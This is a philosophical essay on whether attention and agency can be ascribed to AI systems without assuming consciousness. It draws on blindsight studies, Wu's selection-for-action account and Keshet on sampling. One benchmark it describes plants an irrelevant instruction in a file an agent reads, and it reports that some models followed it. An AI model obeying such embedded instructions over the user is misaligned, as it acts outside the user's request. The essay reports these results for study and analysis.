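# Attributing attention and agency to machine learning systems without assuming consciousness

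## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists and philosophers first studied attention and agency in people and other animals. To attend is, roughly, to select some of the available information over the rest. To be an agent is to act, rather than only to have things happen in or to oneself. Both words are now constantly used to describe deep-learning systems, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, and philosophers dispute whether such systems attend and act in any sense a psychologist would recognise. It may be possible to answer this without settling whether the systems are conscious, if the standards for attention and agency concern only what a system does and what makes it do so. Many people, however, expect the answer to depend on consciousness.

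In *No More, No Less* (May 2026), Mavali, Pape and colleagues gave ten AI systems command-line tasks and left something necessary out of each request. In one task, the user wants missing database records recovered and saved to a new file. A file the system reads along the way contains two remarks. One explains that the database's log of recent changes is damaged and needs repair. The other is an instruction to save the version number of the operating system's kernel, which has nothing to do with the request. Claude Opus 4.7 acted on the remark about the log and ignored the instruction about the kernel, writing "I'll ignore — not from the user." GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on both.

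The pattern held across the benchmark's 89 tasks. Opus ignored the irrelevant instruction in 94% of the runs that included it, GPT-5.5 in 27% and Gemini in 12%. Their completion rates after seeing the necessary remark differed much less, at 77% for Opus, 85% for GPT-5.5 and 75% for Gemini, counting only tasks that each could solve from full instructions. The same issue arises with whole files. In the simulations in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), agents that saw only a list of file names opened about 20% of the irrelevant files on average.

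The natural description of the episode, that Opus attended to the damaged log and acted to recover the records, contains two causal claims. The first is that both remarks were available to Opus and it selected one because it was relevant to the request, so it would have selected the other if the user had asked about the kernel. The second is that Opus issued its commands because of what they would bring about. A system could recover every record even if both claims were false of it. Neither claim is about what the episode was like for the system, if it was like anything.

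### Consciousness, and claims that leave it open

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two notions within it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state has it if there is something it is like for the system to be in that state. Access consciousness is the availability of information to a system for reasoning, report and action, whether or not the system feels anything. Stoljar notes in *In Praise of Poise* that Block requires the information to be "poised" for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech, so a disposition to use it is enough. From here on, "consciousness" without an adjective means phenomenal consciousness.

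In the database case, the remark about the log affected the commands Opus issued and the text it wrote. This partly meets Block's definition of access consciousness, though his use of "rational" means that information must do more than have effects. It is no evidence that Opus felt anything. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that duplicates a human in every function but has no experience. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain.

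A functional attribution credits a system with a capacity because of the causal role its states play, without claiming that the system feels anything. People routinely make such attributions about one another. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. This belief is part of why she packs a passport for Zurich, but it is implausible that holding it feels like anything. Semler extends the point to desires and intentions. Desire is a harder case because some theories tie it to pleasure, but Semler argues that wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not involve any feeling either.

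Leaving open whether a language model is conscious is different from denying it, because a denial needs a theory of what consciousness requires. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some philosophers tie consciousness to living, metabolising bodies, while others allow for conscious machines in principle but find that current models lack features, such as feedback loops, that leading theories treat as necessary. By contrast, in a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT. Functional attributions are neutral on whether a model is conscious, so the claim that Opus selected the relevant remark stands whether or not Opus feels anything. This neutrality would fail only if attention or agency themselves required consciousness, as some philosophers think, because attributing either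 would then mean attributing consciousness too.

### Grades of agency

People who disagree about whether a machine is an agent may have different grades of agency in mind. The least demanding is minimal agency, which a system has if it interacts with an environment over time and produces outputs because of their effects. Semler notes that bacteria and simple reinforcement-learning programs count as agents on minimal views.

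On what Semler describes as the standard theory of acting for reasons, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A moral agent can also act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers act but lack moral concepts, so Semler counts them as agents but not moral agents.

The claim that Opus acted to recover the records attributes at least minimal agency to it. Whether Opus acted for reasons is a separate question, which depends on whether it has states that play the roles of belief and desire. Neither claim implies that it deserves praise or blame. These grades of agency are only rough. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers a profile that rates a system separately on its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its ability to affect its surroundings directly, plan far ahead and act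 for reasons. A system can rate high on one dimension and low on another. The database agent, for example, can rewrite files on a real machine but does nothing until someone sends it a request.

### How engineers make such a system

A deep-learning system is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. Its simple units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. Engineers choose a training objective, usually a loss function, which scores the system's performance on an example, with lower scores for better performance. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, then adjusts the weights to lower the score.

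The usual algorithm is gradient descent. For every weight it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (one for each weight) and η for the step size. Training repeats this step over millions or billions of examples.

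In supervised learning, each example comes with the output the engineers want, and the loss measures how far the system's output is from it. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores the system's output instead of supplying the right one, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This difference matters for agency because a reward can depend on an output's effects, whereas a supervised loss depends only on how well the output matches a recorded one.

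A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. The standard loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so each training step pushes the model towards what people wrote. Engineers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding.

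A language agent is a language model run in a loop with memory and tools, so that its outputs change what it receives next. In the database task, the model writes a command, the surrounding software (the "scaffolding") runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes another command. Mavali and colleagues used the same scaffolding for all ten systems, so the gap between 94% and 12% comes from the models. Training is over by this point, so the agent receives no loss or reward while it repairs the log, and whatever steers it has to be in its weights and its input.

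### Two borrowed words

Machine learning has technical uses of "attention" and "agent", and neither can decide whether a system attends or acts.

Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which includes an operation named attention. This operation computes attention weights, the numbers by which the model mixes information from different positions in its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the mechanism "helps the model to focus on the most relevant parts" of the input, which a reader can easily take in the psychological sense. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, consider the likeness between the operation and psychological attention superficial and negligible. That verdict is too quick if it means that nothing in a transformer could amount to psychological attention, since the operation's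 name isn't evidence for or against that capacity. But the operation by itself isn't evidence of the capacity either, because a transformer computes attention weights whether its output follows the remark about the log or the one about the kernel.

"Agent" is an engineering category too. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 products that had some autonomy, pursued complex goals, interacted directly with an environment and had a degree of generality. A product met the complex-goal criterion if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request, and the interaction criterion if it had write access to a computer and a choice of tools. They use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, and attribute no consciousness or human-like agency to the products. Bello and Bridewell (2017), in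 *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, had already found AI's notion of an agent too coarse and proposed dividing it by degrees of control.

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) see little harm in borrowing terms such as "memory" and "learning" for machines, because these either have a distinct computing sense or are broad enough to cover machines. They treat "agency", "perception" and "awareness" differently. There are long-running disputes about what evidence would justify applying these terms even to animals, and the terms invite conclusions about moral status. Anyone who applies them to a machine in their full sense takes on the same burden of proof.

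### Produced by optimisation, or carrying it out

Meeting that burden is hard because training optimises all these systems for good performance. Being produced by an optimisation process is different from carrying one out. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes to find one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system does this is a fact about its internal structure that its behaviour alone does not settle.

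Training a network by gradient descent is an optimisation, so most of what the trained network does is at least optimised behaviour, meaning behaviour that scores well because training selected it, whether or not the network represents or pursues any goal. Some networks may do more. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that a network trained to push boxes onto targets forms plans internally and considers variations on them, although nobody built a planner into it. The evidence comes from the network's internal states, not its success at the puzzle. Search is also different from agency. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that concern them, and the definition of minimal agency above does not mention it.

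The way a model was trained does not prove the sceptic right either. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that predicting tokens is all a language model does because training minimised its errors in predicting them. A training objective shapes a system but does not fully describe what the system comes to do, and later stages of training reward other things.

Good performance also doesn't show which goal a system has, even if it has one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which goal the agent had learned. The same problem has arisen in testing a real network for understanding. Shevlin and Halina discuss ToMnet, which passed a false-belief task, a standard test of whether someone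 understands that another person can be mistaken. Psychologists would say that it did so by predicting behaviour, without attributing beliefs.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from the middle of recorded tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving everything else unchanged. The models could ask what the task was, but in ALFWorld, a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf, and 28.9% when a choice was still open. A run of sensible-looking actions can therefore continue with no intelligible task behind it, though the result does not show that the model disregards a task when it has one.

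Liu and colleagues suggest how training could lead to this. A model can predict a recorded action by checking what the task requires or by continuing a familiar sequence of operations, and both reduce the loss. Opus may have repaired the log because the user wanted the missing records, or because repairs usually follow remarks about damaged logs. A successful repair fits both explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the user wants, keep everything else the same, and see whether Opus's commands change.

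## Whether attention and agency can occur without consciousness

An experiment like that could show what guides Opus's commands. If attending and acting require consciousness, it would not establish that Opus does either, because a system that felt nothing might respond to the change the same way. There is a good deal of experimental evidence on whether attention requires consciousness, most of it from people who respond to things they do not see. The dispute about agency depends much more on what "agency" should mean.

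### Attention to unseen things

Blindsight can follow damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they are often right. The best-studied patient, GY, has the condition in the right half of his visual field. According to Mole's *Attention and Consciousness* (2008), a spontaneous remark by GY during a break in an earlier experiment led Robert Kentridge and Charles Heywood to test whether he could direct his attention within the blind area.

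They used cueing, a standard method in which a signal indicates where a target is likely to appear and the experimenter measures how much it helps. Tones marked the moments when a circle might appear in the blind area, and GY guessed whether one had. In one version, an arrow at the centre of the screen, where he could see it, pointed to the likely location. In another, the cue was a pair of bars inside the blind area, just above and below that location. When the bars faded in and out, he was never aware of them, and he said he would be "none the wiser" if the experimenters stopped using the cues. Both kinds of cue made his guesses faster and more accurate. In *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) then had GY judge the orientation of a stimulus. He was faster when a cue had directed him to its location and no less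 accurate, so he had not gained speed by making more errors.

Monkeys show the effect too, so it is not limited to one patient. In *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017) tested two monkeys after removing the primary visual cortex on one side. An arrow indicated the correct side of the screen on 80% of trials, and both monkeys moved their eyes to the target sooner when the arrow was correct. For targets in the affected half of the visual field, one monkey also needed less contrast to reach a fixed level of accuracy (0.58 after a correct arrow, 0.63 after a misleading one). Monkeys cannot describe their experience, so the evidence that they do not see these targets is that they fail to report them when the task lets them answer that nothing is there.

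Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008), in *Attended but unseen*, looked for the same effect in four people with normal sight. On the critical trials, an arrow pointed to one of two positions, above or below the centre of the screen. A red disc and a green disc then appeared briefly, one at each position, before a coloured ring around each position hid them from awareness. Both rings had the same colour, which the participant reported by pressing a button. A hidden disc speeds this response if its colour matches the rings and slows it otherwise. Because the rings were identical, the arrow could affect the response only by changing how strongly each hidden disc influenced it, and it did so in all four participants. None of them had noticed any discs. In a follow-up, each had to pick which of two sequences contained discs, and over 1,400 trials nobody did better than chance.

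A faster response is not necessarily evidence of attention. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (March 2026) describes an effect in which people detect a target sooner if it reaches the same eye as a preceding cue, although they cannot tell which eye that is. The study treats this as attention without awareness. Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, points out that a cue to one eye temporarily strengthens the processing of whatever that eye receives, which would produce the advantage without attention. This explanation is hard to apply to an arrow at the centre of the screen, because the arrow indicates a location without stimulating it.

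Mole's own objection in 2008 was that GY may have been attending to a place and not to the circle that appeared there. The eye's natural blind spot provides a similar case. If you close your right eye, stare at a cross with the left and move the page until a dot beside the cross vanishes, you have to attend to the dot's location to notice that it has gone. But you are not attending to the dot, because no information about it reaches your brain. GY might likewise have been attending to a region of space, which he was conscious of as part of the space around him even though he saw nothing in it.

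Norman, Heywood and Kentridge (2013), in *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness*, answered this objection using objects that participants could not see. Ten participants looked at a grid of small striped patches. Two rectangles in the grid differed from their surroundings only in the direction of their stripes, and all the patches switched between vertical and horizontal every 30 milliseconds, so the participants saw only flicker. A white disc flashed as a cue, and then participants had to report the colour of a red or green disc. On half the trials, the coloured disc appeared away from the cue, always at the same distance. Participants took 482.9 milliseconds on average when the cue and the coloured disc were in the same rectangle, and 488.8 when they were in different ones.

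The six-millisecond difference was small but statistically reliable (p = 0.008), and its size was typical for this effect even when the objects are visible. The participants could not detect the rectangles even after learning what to look for. Their average sensitivity was 0.01, where zero means guessing. In a second experiment, 20 other people showed the same advantage and could not tell the same-rectangle trials from the rest.

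These results changed Mole's mind. In *Attention to Unseen Objects*, Mole (2014) concluded that people were attending to the unseen rectangles, because the rectangles' boundaries determined where attention spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* treats such findings as only suggestive. That caution seems right about the general theory of attention, but anyone who accepts cueing effects as a sign of attention in ordinary vision needs a reason to reject them when the objects are unseen.

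The experiments are nonetheless a limited precedent for language agents. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, describes a test in which GY had to respond with the opposite of what a stimulus showed, answering "right" to an arrow that pointed left. He performed at chance, although he could respond correctly to the same kind of stimulus when he only had to give the direction shown. The unseen information could guide a direct response, but he could not put it to a new use. Opus, by contrast, set aside the instruction about the kernel and wrote down why. In people, such flexible, reportable selection normally comes with conscious experience. The human evidence therefore shows that simple selection can happen without awareness of the thing selected, but it provides much less evidence about the kind of selection Opus appears to make.

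### The dissociation thesis

Haladjian and Montemayor (2016), in *Artificial consciousness and the consciousness-attention dissociation*, generalise from findings like these and hold that the basic forms of attention do not need phenomenal consciousness. Part of their argument is that many animals have routines for selecting colour, shape and motion, which probably evolved before conscious attention. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, defend a partial dissociation, on which attention is never sufficient for consciousness but every form of consciousness needs some form of attention. Others, such as the neuroscientist Christof Koch, think that each can occur without the other. Both views allow a system to attend without being conscious.

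Haladjian and Montemayor apply their thesis to machines. They allow that computer-vision systems may have the selective processing that attention involves, and that an AI system could achieve access consciousness. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) adds that attention is enough for epistemic agency, the autonomous use of capacities that produce knowledge. But he also ties attention to an agent's needs.

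Haladjian and Montemayor also say that machines with these attention routines would still lack consciousness, since the routines do not require it. This does not follow, because a function that does not require consciousness can still occur with it. Their denial of machine consciousness rests on other arguments, mainly that phenomenal consciousness is a biological process and that a simulated emotion is not an emotion. Someone can reject both of these arguments and still accept that attention can occur without consciousness.

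### Accounts that build consciousness in

William James gave the best-known definition of attention in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he wrote that "focalization, concentration, of consciousness are of its essence". By that definition, GY was not attending to the circles, and no machine attends unless it is conscious. James's account of how people attend is less demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified two processes: adjusting the sense organs, and preparing for the object by imagining it. A camera that focuses itself does something like the first, whether or not it can imagine anything.

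Everyday usage seems to favour James. Mole informally surveyed sixteen women in campus cafés about how a baby's cry can wake a mother who sleeps through similar noises. Only one found it natural to say that the mother attends to the cry without being conscious of it, while twelve would say that she is conscious of it without attending to it. The survey is some evidence about how people use the word "attend", but it cannot show which processes in a sleeping brain depend on experience.

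More recent philosophers have argued that attention requires consciousness, which James made part of its definition. Declan Smithies holds that attention is what makes information fully accessible for the rational control of thought and action, and that wholly unconscious processing has no connection to rationality of this kind. Sebastian Watzl's 2011 account treats attention as a structure in the stream of consciousness, with some parts of experience more central than others. Mole thinks the experiment with invisible rectangles refutes both accounts. The participants had no rational access to the rectangles, and the rectangles were not part of their experience, central or peripheral.

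Smithies could answer that the cue therefore drew something other than attention. Mole had already considered a similar answer about GY and found it question-begging, because the main reason for not calling it attention is the assumption that attention must be conscious. This dispute matters little for judging a machine. Even if Smithies is right to reserve the word for conscious cases, people can still select information about things they do not experience and use it in a response. A functional attribution of attention credits the machine with that capacity.

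Jesse Prinz's theory is harder to reconcile with neutrality because it explains consciousness in terms of attention. He holds that consciousness arises when a system attends to a perceptual representation at an intermediate level of processing. Attending to information, for Prinz, means making it available to working memory. If he is right and a machine has representations of this kind, then attributing attention to it would also commit us to calling it conscious. Mole replies that attention cannot be what Prinz says it is, because nothing suggests that the invisible rectangles became available to working memory. But Mole acknowledges that making such representations available to working memory could still explain consciousness, even if that process isn't attention. Attention schema theory, which traces consciousness to a system's model of its own attention, raises a similar possibility.

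Both theories show how a functional attribution can be neutral about consciousness. The attribution may imply that a system is conscious when combined with a theory of consciousness, but the person making it does not have to adopt such a theory.

### A conscious subject in the background

Every human case of attention without awareness comes from someone who is conscious of many other things. GY was awake throughout his experiments, heard the tones, saw the arrow and understood what the experimenters wanted. The participants who could not see the rectangles still saw the flickering grid, the cue and the coloured disc.

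Mole recognised this in 2008 and worded the disputed claim to allow for it, saying that a person who attends to a thing is conscious of that thing. The invisible rectangles are a counterexample to that claim, but not to the weaker claim that anything which attends must be conscious of something. Someone who holds the weaker claim can accept every result above and still deny that an unconscious machine could attend.

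The strength of this position depends on what the background consciousness contributes. In the experiment with the fading bars, GY experienced neither the cue nor the target, but he did experience being in a laboratory with a task to do, which explains why he was guessing at all. However, a task can guide selection because the brain represents it, and nobody has shown that this guidance also depends on how having the task feels. There is no obvious way to test this in people, because dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia remove the ability to follow instructions along with experience.

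The objection therefore blocks only the inference from human attention without awareness to attention in something with no experience at all. It gives no reason to think that such attention is impossible. To support the inference, Mole offers the example of a football team. He suggests that Manchester United can literally pay more attention to defence in the first half of a match than in the second, though no one supposes that the team has experiences beyond those of its players. A referee for the journal complained that this is a different use of the word. The players are also conscious, and their attention makes up the team's. The example gives some support to the idea that the thing which attends need not itself be a subject of experience, but it isn't a case of attention in the absence of all consciousness.

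Mole also concludes from the example of the team that attributions of attention are fundamentally about agency. Wayne Wu makes the same connection in his account, on which a subject attends to what it selects in order to guide a response. On both accounts, attention can occur without consciousness only if agency can.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents of the sort that can bear responsibility. Some of the argument concerns how they produce text. A transformer gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

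p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1.

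Because of the random draw, the same request can lead to different outputs on different runs, which can look like a choice between alternatives. Keshet denies that it is one, because a random draw makes an output unpredictable but does not make the system its author. This is hard to dispute, but any choice would have to come before the draw. If Opus repaired the log because the repair was relevant to the request, then the relevance had its effect when the network computed the scores. At a temperature near zero, the randomness disappears but this computation remains. Randomness is therefore a bad reason to call a language model an agent, but Keshet's point leaves open whether there is a good one.

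Keshet's main argument concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. When a person thinks there is a dog in a yard, the thought means something to that person, and if there is no dog, the person is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22 °C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it, so its intentionality is derived. A faulty thermometer malfunctions but is not mistaken about anything. Keshet holds that a responsible agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must also take its actions as its own. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise whether they kept it, and can stand by it or repudiate it. On this view, language models have no standpoint from which to do these things.

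Some of the support for this verdict is out of date. Keshet writes that these models learn to predict the next token of human text and never sample their own outputs during training. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, which trains them on their own sampled outputs. Keshet also contends that a system trained only on text has no contact with what the text is about, and that models which also take in images or sound make too little use of them to solve this problem. But an agent that runs a command and reads the result has at least limited contact with the machine it is working on. These points weaken the argument from how the models work, though they don't establish intrinsic intentionality.

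Functionalists have a more general reply, because they hold that a state is a belief or an intention in virtue of its causal role. If a state in the network carries information about the log, combines with a representation of the request and leads to a repair, it may be about the log in the same way that a person's belief would be. Keshet answers that equivalence in input and output does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalism concerns the organisation that connects inputs to outputs, and two systems can behave alike while differing in that organisation, so a functional attribution needs more than useful prediction. Keshet's objection works better against the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

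The phrase "meaningful for the system" is still ambiguous. If it means that the system feels something when it represents the log, the argument requires phenomenal consciousness, and the functionalist will ask why a belief should need that. If it means that the system itself uses the representation, detects when it is wrong and corrects it, then intrinsic intentionality is a functional property that experiments can look for. Keshet stays neutral about the metaphysical basis of intentionality and so does not settle which is meant. Searle, whose work Keshet draws on, took the first view and thought that only conscious beings have intentionality. Haladjian and Montemayor agree with Searle that phenomenal consciousness is biological, but side with his critics on whether intentionality requires it.

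Ownership of an action also has a functional side and a felt side. Keshet contrasts deliberate deception, which we blame on the deceiver, with harm that someone causes during an epileptic seizure. A functionalist can explain the contrast without mentioning a feeling of authorship, because the deceiver's intentions caused the deception and the other person's intentions had no part in the seizure. Similarly, a system with a commitment in the functional sense would keep to it under pressure, notice when it had departed from it, and either return to it or give it up for a reason. Keshet doubts that language models do this and imagines one that tells a user to keep promises but elsewhere defends breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. One could test whether a particular model has that capacity.

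Keshet also argues that language models lack free will even by the compatibilist standard, which requires an agent's actions to respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what the models do. But a statistical system could still respond to reasons, just as a brain made of neurons can. The evidence so far is mixed. Opus usually ignored the instruction that was irrelevant to its task, as we would expect of a system that responds to reasons. Liu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting when they had blanked out the task description, which fits Keshet's view better.

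### Moral agency

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which more plausibly requires consciousness than agency in general does. We can count a bacterium as a minimal agent without knowing whether it is conscious. But a being that deserves blame has to understand what it did wrong, and perhaps be able to suffer for it.

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), argues that each of the standard conditions for moral agency presupposes consciousness. Accountability is the clearest example, because it is hard to see how anyone could punish or reward something that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Carissa Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), bases a similar conclusion on moral understanding. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone, and that an algorithm that feels nothing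 can treat values only as weighted items on a list. Haladjian and Montemayor add that human moral reasoning depends on emotion and empathy, which they think no program can have, even one with rules against stealing or causing injury.

Semler takes the opposite view and argues that if beliefs, desires and intentions do not have to feel like anything, a system without consciousness could in principle have moral concepts and act from moral reasons. A reply to Véliz might cite people born unable to feel pain, who can still learn that burning someone is wrong and refrain for that reason. But these people still feel fear, grief and other kinds of discomfort, so the example has the same weakness as the blindsight cases, which also involve people who are otherwise conscious. The example also does not answer Himma's point about punishment. Semler may be right that moral agency is possible without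 consciousness, but anyone who calls an existing system a moral agent is taking a side in this dispute.

Denying moral agency to a language model affects who is responsible for what it does, even if the question of whether agency requires consciousness remains open. Keshet assigns that responsibility to the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. They can be responsible even if the system is an agent in the minimal sense, just as a dog's owner can be liable for what the dog does.

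If tests of Opus's behaviour and internal workings support the two claims about the database task, one can say that Opus selected the remark about the log to guide its commands, and that it issued those commands because of what they would bring about, without settling whether Opus is conscious. The same applies to goal-directed action, which is defined by how an action depends on the expected outcome and that outcome's value. To say that Opus acted for reasons, one must also accept that a state can be a belief or a desire because of its causal role, which Searle would not accept. Calling Opus attentive in James's sense, or blaming it for a damaged database, requires a view about whether it is conscious.

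## What a system must do to count as attending

On Wu's account, Opus attended to the remark about the damaged log if it selected the remark to guide its commands. Other philosophers set different standards, and a machine could meet one while failing another.

Almost everyone agrees that attention is a kind of selection, but many things select without attending to anything. Jennings (2020), in *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, mentions a coffee filter, which lets the liquid through and holds back the grounds, and a gumball machine, which arbitrarily separates one gumball from the others. A single neuron also selects if it fires only when it detects light at a particular location. Wu's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the light receptors in the retina, which pick out certain wavelengths. If selection were enough for attention, a coffee filter would be attending,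 and so would every program that discards part of its input.

Psychologists once narrowed the idea of attention by appealing to limited capacity, but limited capacity alone does not separate attention from filtering. In experiments from the 1950s, people heard a different stream of speech in each ear and repeated one stream aloud. They could report little about the other beyond simple features such as its pitch. Donald Broadbent concluded that the brain has a bottleneck and needs a filter to avoid overload. Jennings points out, however, that one selective neuron could feed another, like one coffee filter above another, without the animal as a whole selecting anything.

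The limit on attention may not be in the brain's capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Ulric Neisser and colleagues trained people to do two attention-demanding tasks at the same time with little interference. Neisser suggested that the limit is often in coordinating behaviour, since nobody can look in two directions at once. More recent accounts concern what the selection is for, or who does the selecting.

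### Selecting in order to respond

Suppose you can kick either of two balls with either foot. You have four possible kicks and must settle on one. Wu calls this the many-many problem, because there are usually many things to respond to and many ways of responding to each. You solve it by acting, which connects an input to a response. If the sight of the left-hand ball guides your right foot, that visual state is your attention to the ball. In the blog post *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu says that attention "comes for free" with the action, so you don't have to perform a separate act of attending before you kick.

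Something must still select one of these connections. The encyclopedia entry uses the fable of Buridan's donkey, which stands exactly between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. An intention to go left could save it, as could a patch of sunlight that made one bale stand out. Wu calls such influences biases, and they also include habits and past rewards.

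Wu's 2014 book defended a strong claim, that a subject attends to something if and only if it selects that thing for action. More recently, Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, has argued only for a sufficient condition:

If S selects X to guide a response, then S attends to X.

The main argument that selecting something in order to perform a task is sufficient for attending to it is that psychologists already rely on this condition. People asked to repeat the speech in one ear have to select that speech. In a cueing task they select a location to monitor and then a target to report, and in visual search they compare each item with the one they are looking for. In another experiment, people counting the passes in a ball game fail to notice a gorilla, and the explanation is that they selected the ball for counting. The instructions for each task specify a target and a response,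 and a participant who responds without selecting the target spoils the experiment. Wu concludes that anyone who trusts this research has already accepted the sufficient condition.

Researchers have also adapted cueing tasks for rodents, birds and bees. Bees have no neocortex, the part of the brain examined in most research on primate attention. According to Wu, we credit them with attention because they can respond selectively to a location, even if their brains do this very differently from ours. If so, this condition for attention does not rule out machines.

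To apply this account to a machine, we have to say who attends, how, to what and for what response. In the database task, Opus would attend to the remark about the log, through the text it reads, in order to write a repair command. The remark must actually guide the command. Wu makes this point in reply to the philosopher Henry Taylor, who worried that all the background beliefs behind an action would count as things we attend to. Wu answers that beliefs merely available for use are not selected. This is one way attention differs from access consciousness, for which availability is enough.

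The system doesn't have to notice that it is selecting anything. Sebastian Watzl has objected that you can switch on the light in a familiar room without attending to the switch, and Cat Saint-Croix that you can climb stairs without attending to the distance between them, although that distance guides your feet. Wu replies that attention in these cases is automatic. People move their eyes between one and three times a second and are unaware of most of these movements, so they are bad judges of whether they attended to a light switch. This is a good reason to distrust the objections, but it doesn't show that automatic attention was present. Accepting Wu's reply also makes the standard easier for a machine to meet, since a well-trained routine could count as attention.

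### The attentional blink

In *Seeing Circles* (2022), Denis Buehler denies that psychologists rely on Wu's condition. The argument is based on the attentional blink, a lapse that occurs when people look for two targets in a stream of about ten items a second. If the second target appears between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the first, they typically fail to report it. The effect almost disappears if they ignore the first target. The standard explanation is that they cannot attend to the second target so soon after the first, although researchers disagree about whether the failure comes at a later stage, such as storing the target in memory.

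Joo and colleagues (2009) used a digit as the first target and a display of circles as the second. Each display lasted 59 milliseconds, and participants judged whether the circles on the left or the right were larger on average. They were right 69.0% of the time when they also had to identify the digit and 68.9% when they judged only the circles. The delay between the two targets made no difference, so there was no attentional blink. Joo and colleagues concluded that the information needed to judge average size remains available without "focused attention". Buehler takes this as evidence that people can select something to guide a judgement without attending to it.

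Wu replies that the word "focused" matters. Psychologists contrast focused attention, which is directed at individual objects such as a letter or a face, with distributed attention, which is directed at properties of a whole set or scene. Joo and colleagues themselves wrote that people judge average size best when their attention is distributed. On this reading, the experiment shows only that distributed attention is not subject to the attentional blink.

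Buehler also appeals to brain recordings. A signal called the N2pc usually accompanies attention to a target on one side of the visual field, and Buehler treats its absence during a blink as a sign that attention is absent. But researchers compute the N2pc by comparing electrodes on the two sides of the head, so it cannot appear when every item is at the centre of the screen. Most blink experiments present items this way, and nobody concludes that their participants never attend to the first target. Wu is right that a missing N2pc proves little, and the same caution applies to looking in a machine for a counterpart to a human brain signal.

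Wu's reading of the circles experiment is closer to what the experimenters wrote, so the experiment is a weak counterexample. Buehler has a better argument that doesn't depend on the blink. Psychologists use a good deal of background theory to design tasks that people can't do without attending. It doesn't follow that every selection for a task is attention, just as a doctor can use a high temperature to detect an infection without believing that everything hot is infected. The objection matters more for machines than for people, because we have no comparable background theory of how machines do these tasks. Wu can answer that the selection is the attention and not merely a symptom of it, but then the support for his condition has to come from how well it unifies the research, all of which is about animals.

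### Attention without a response

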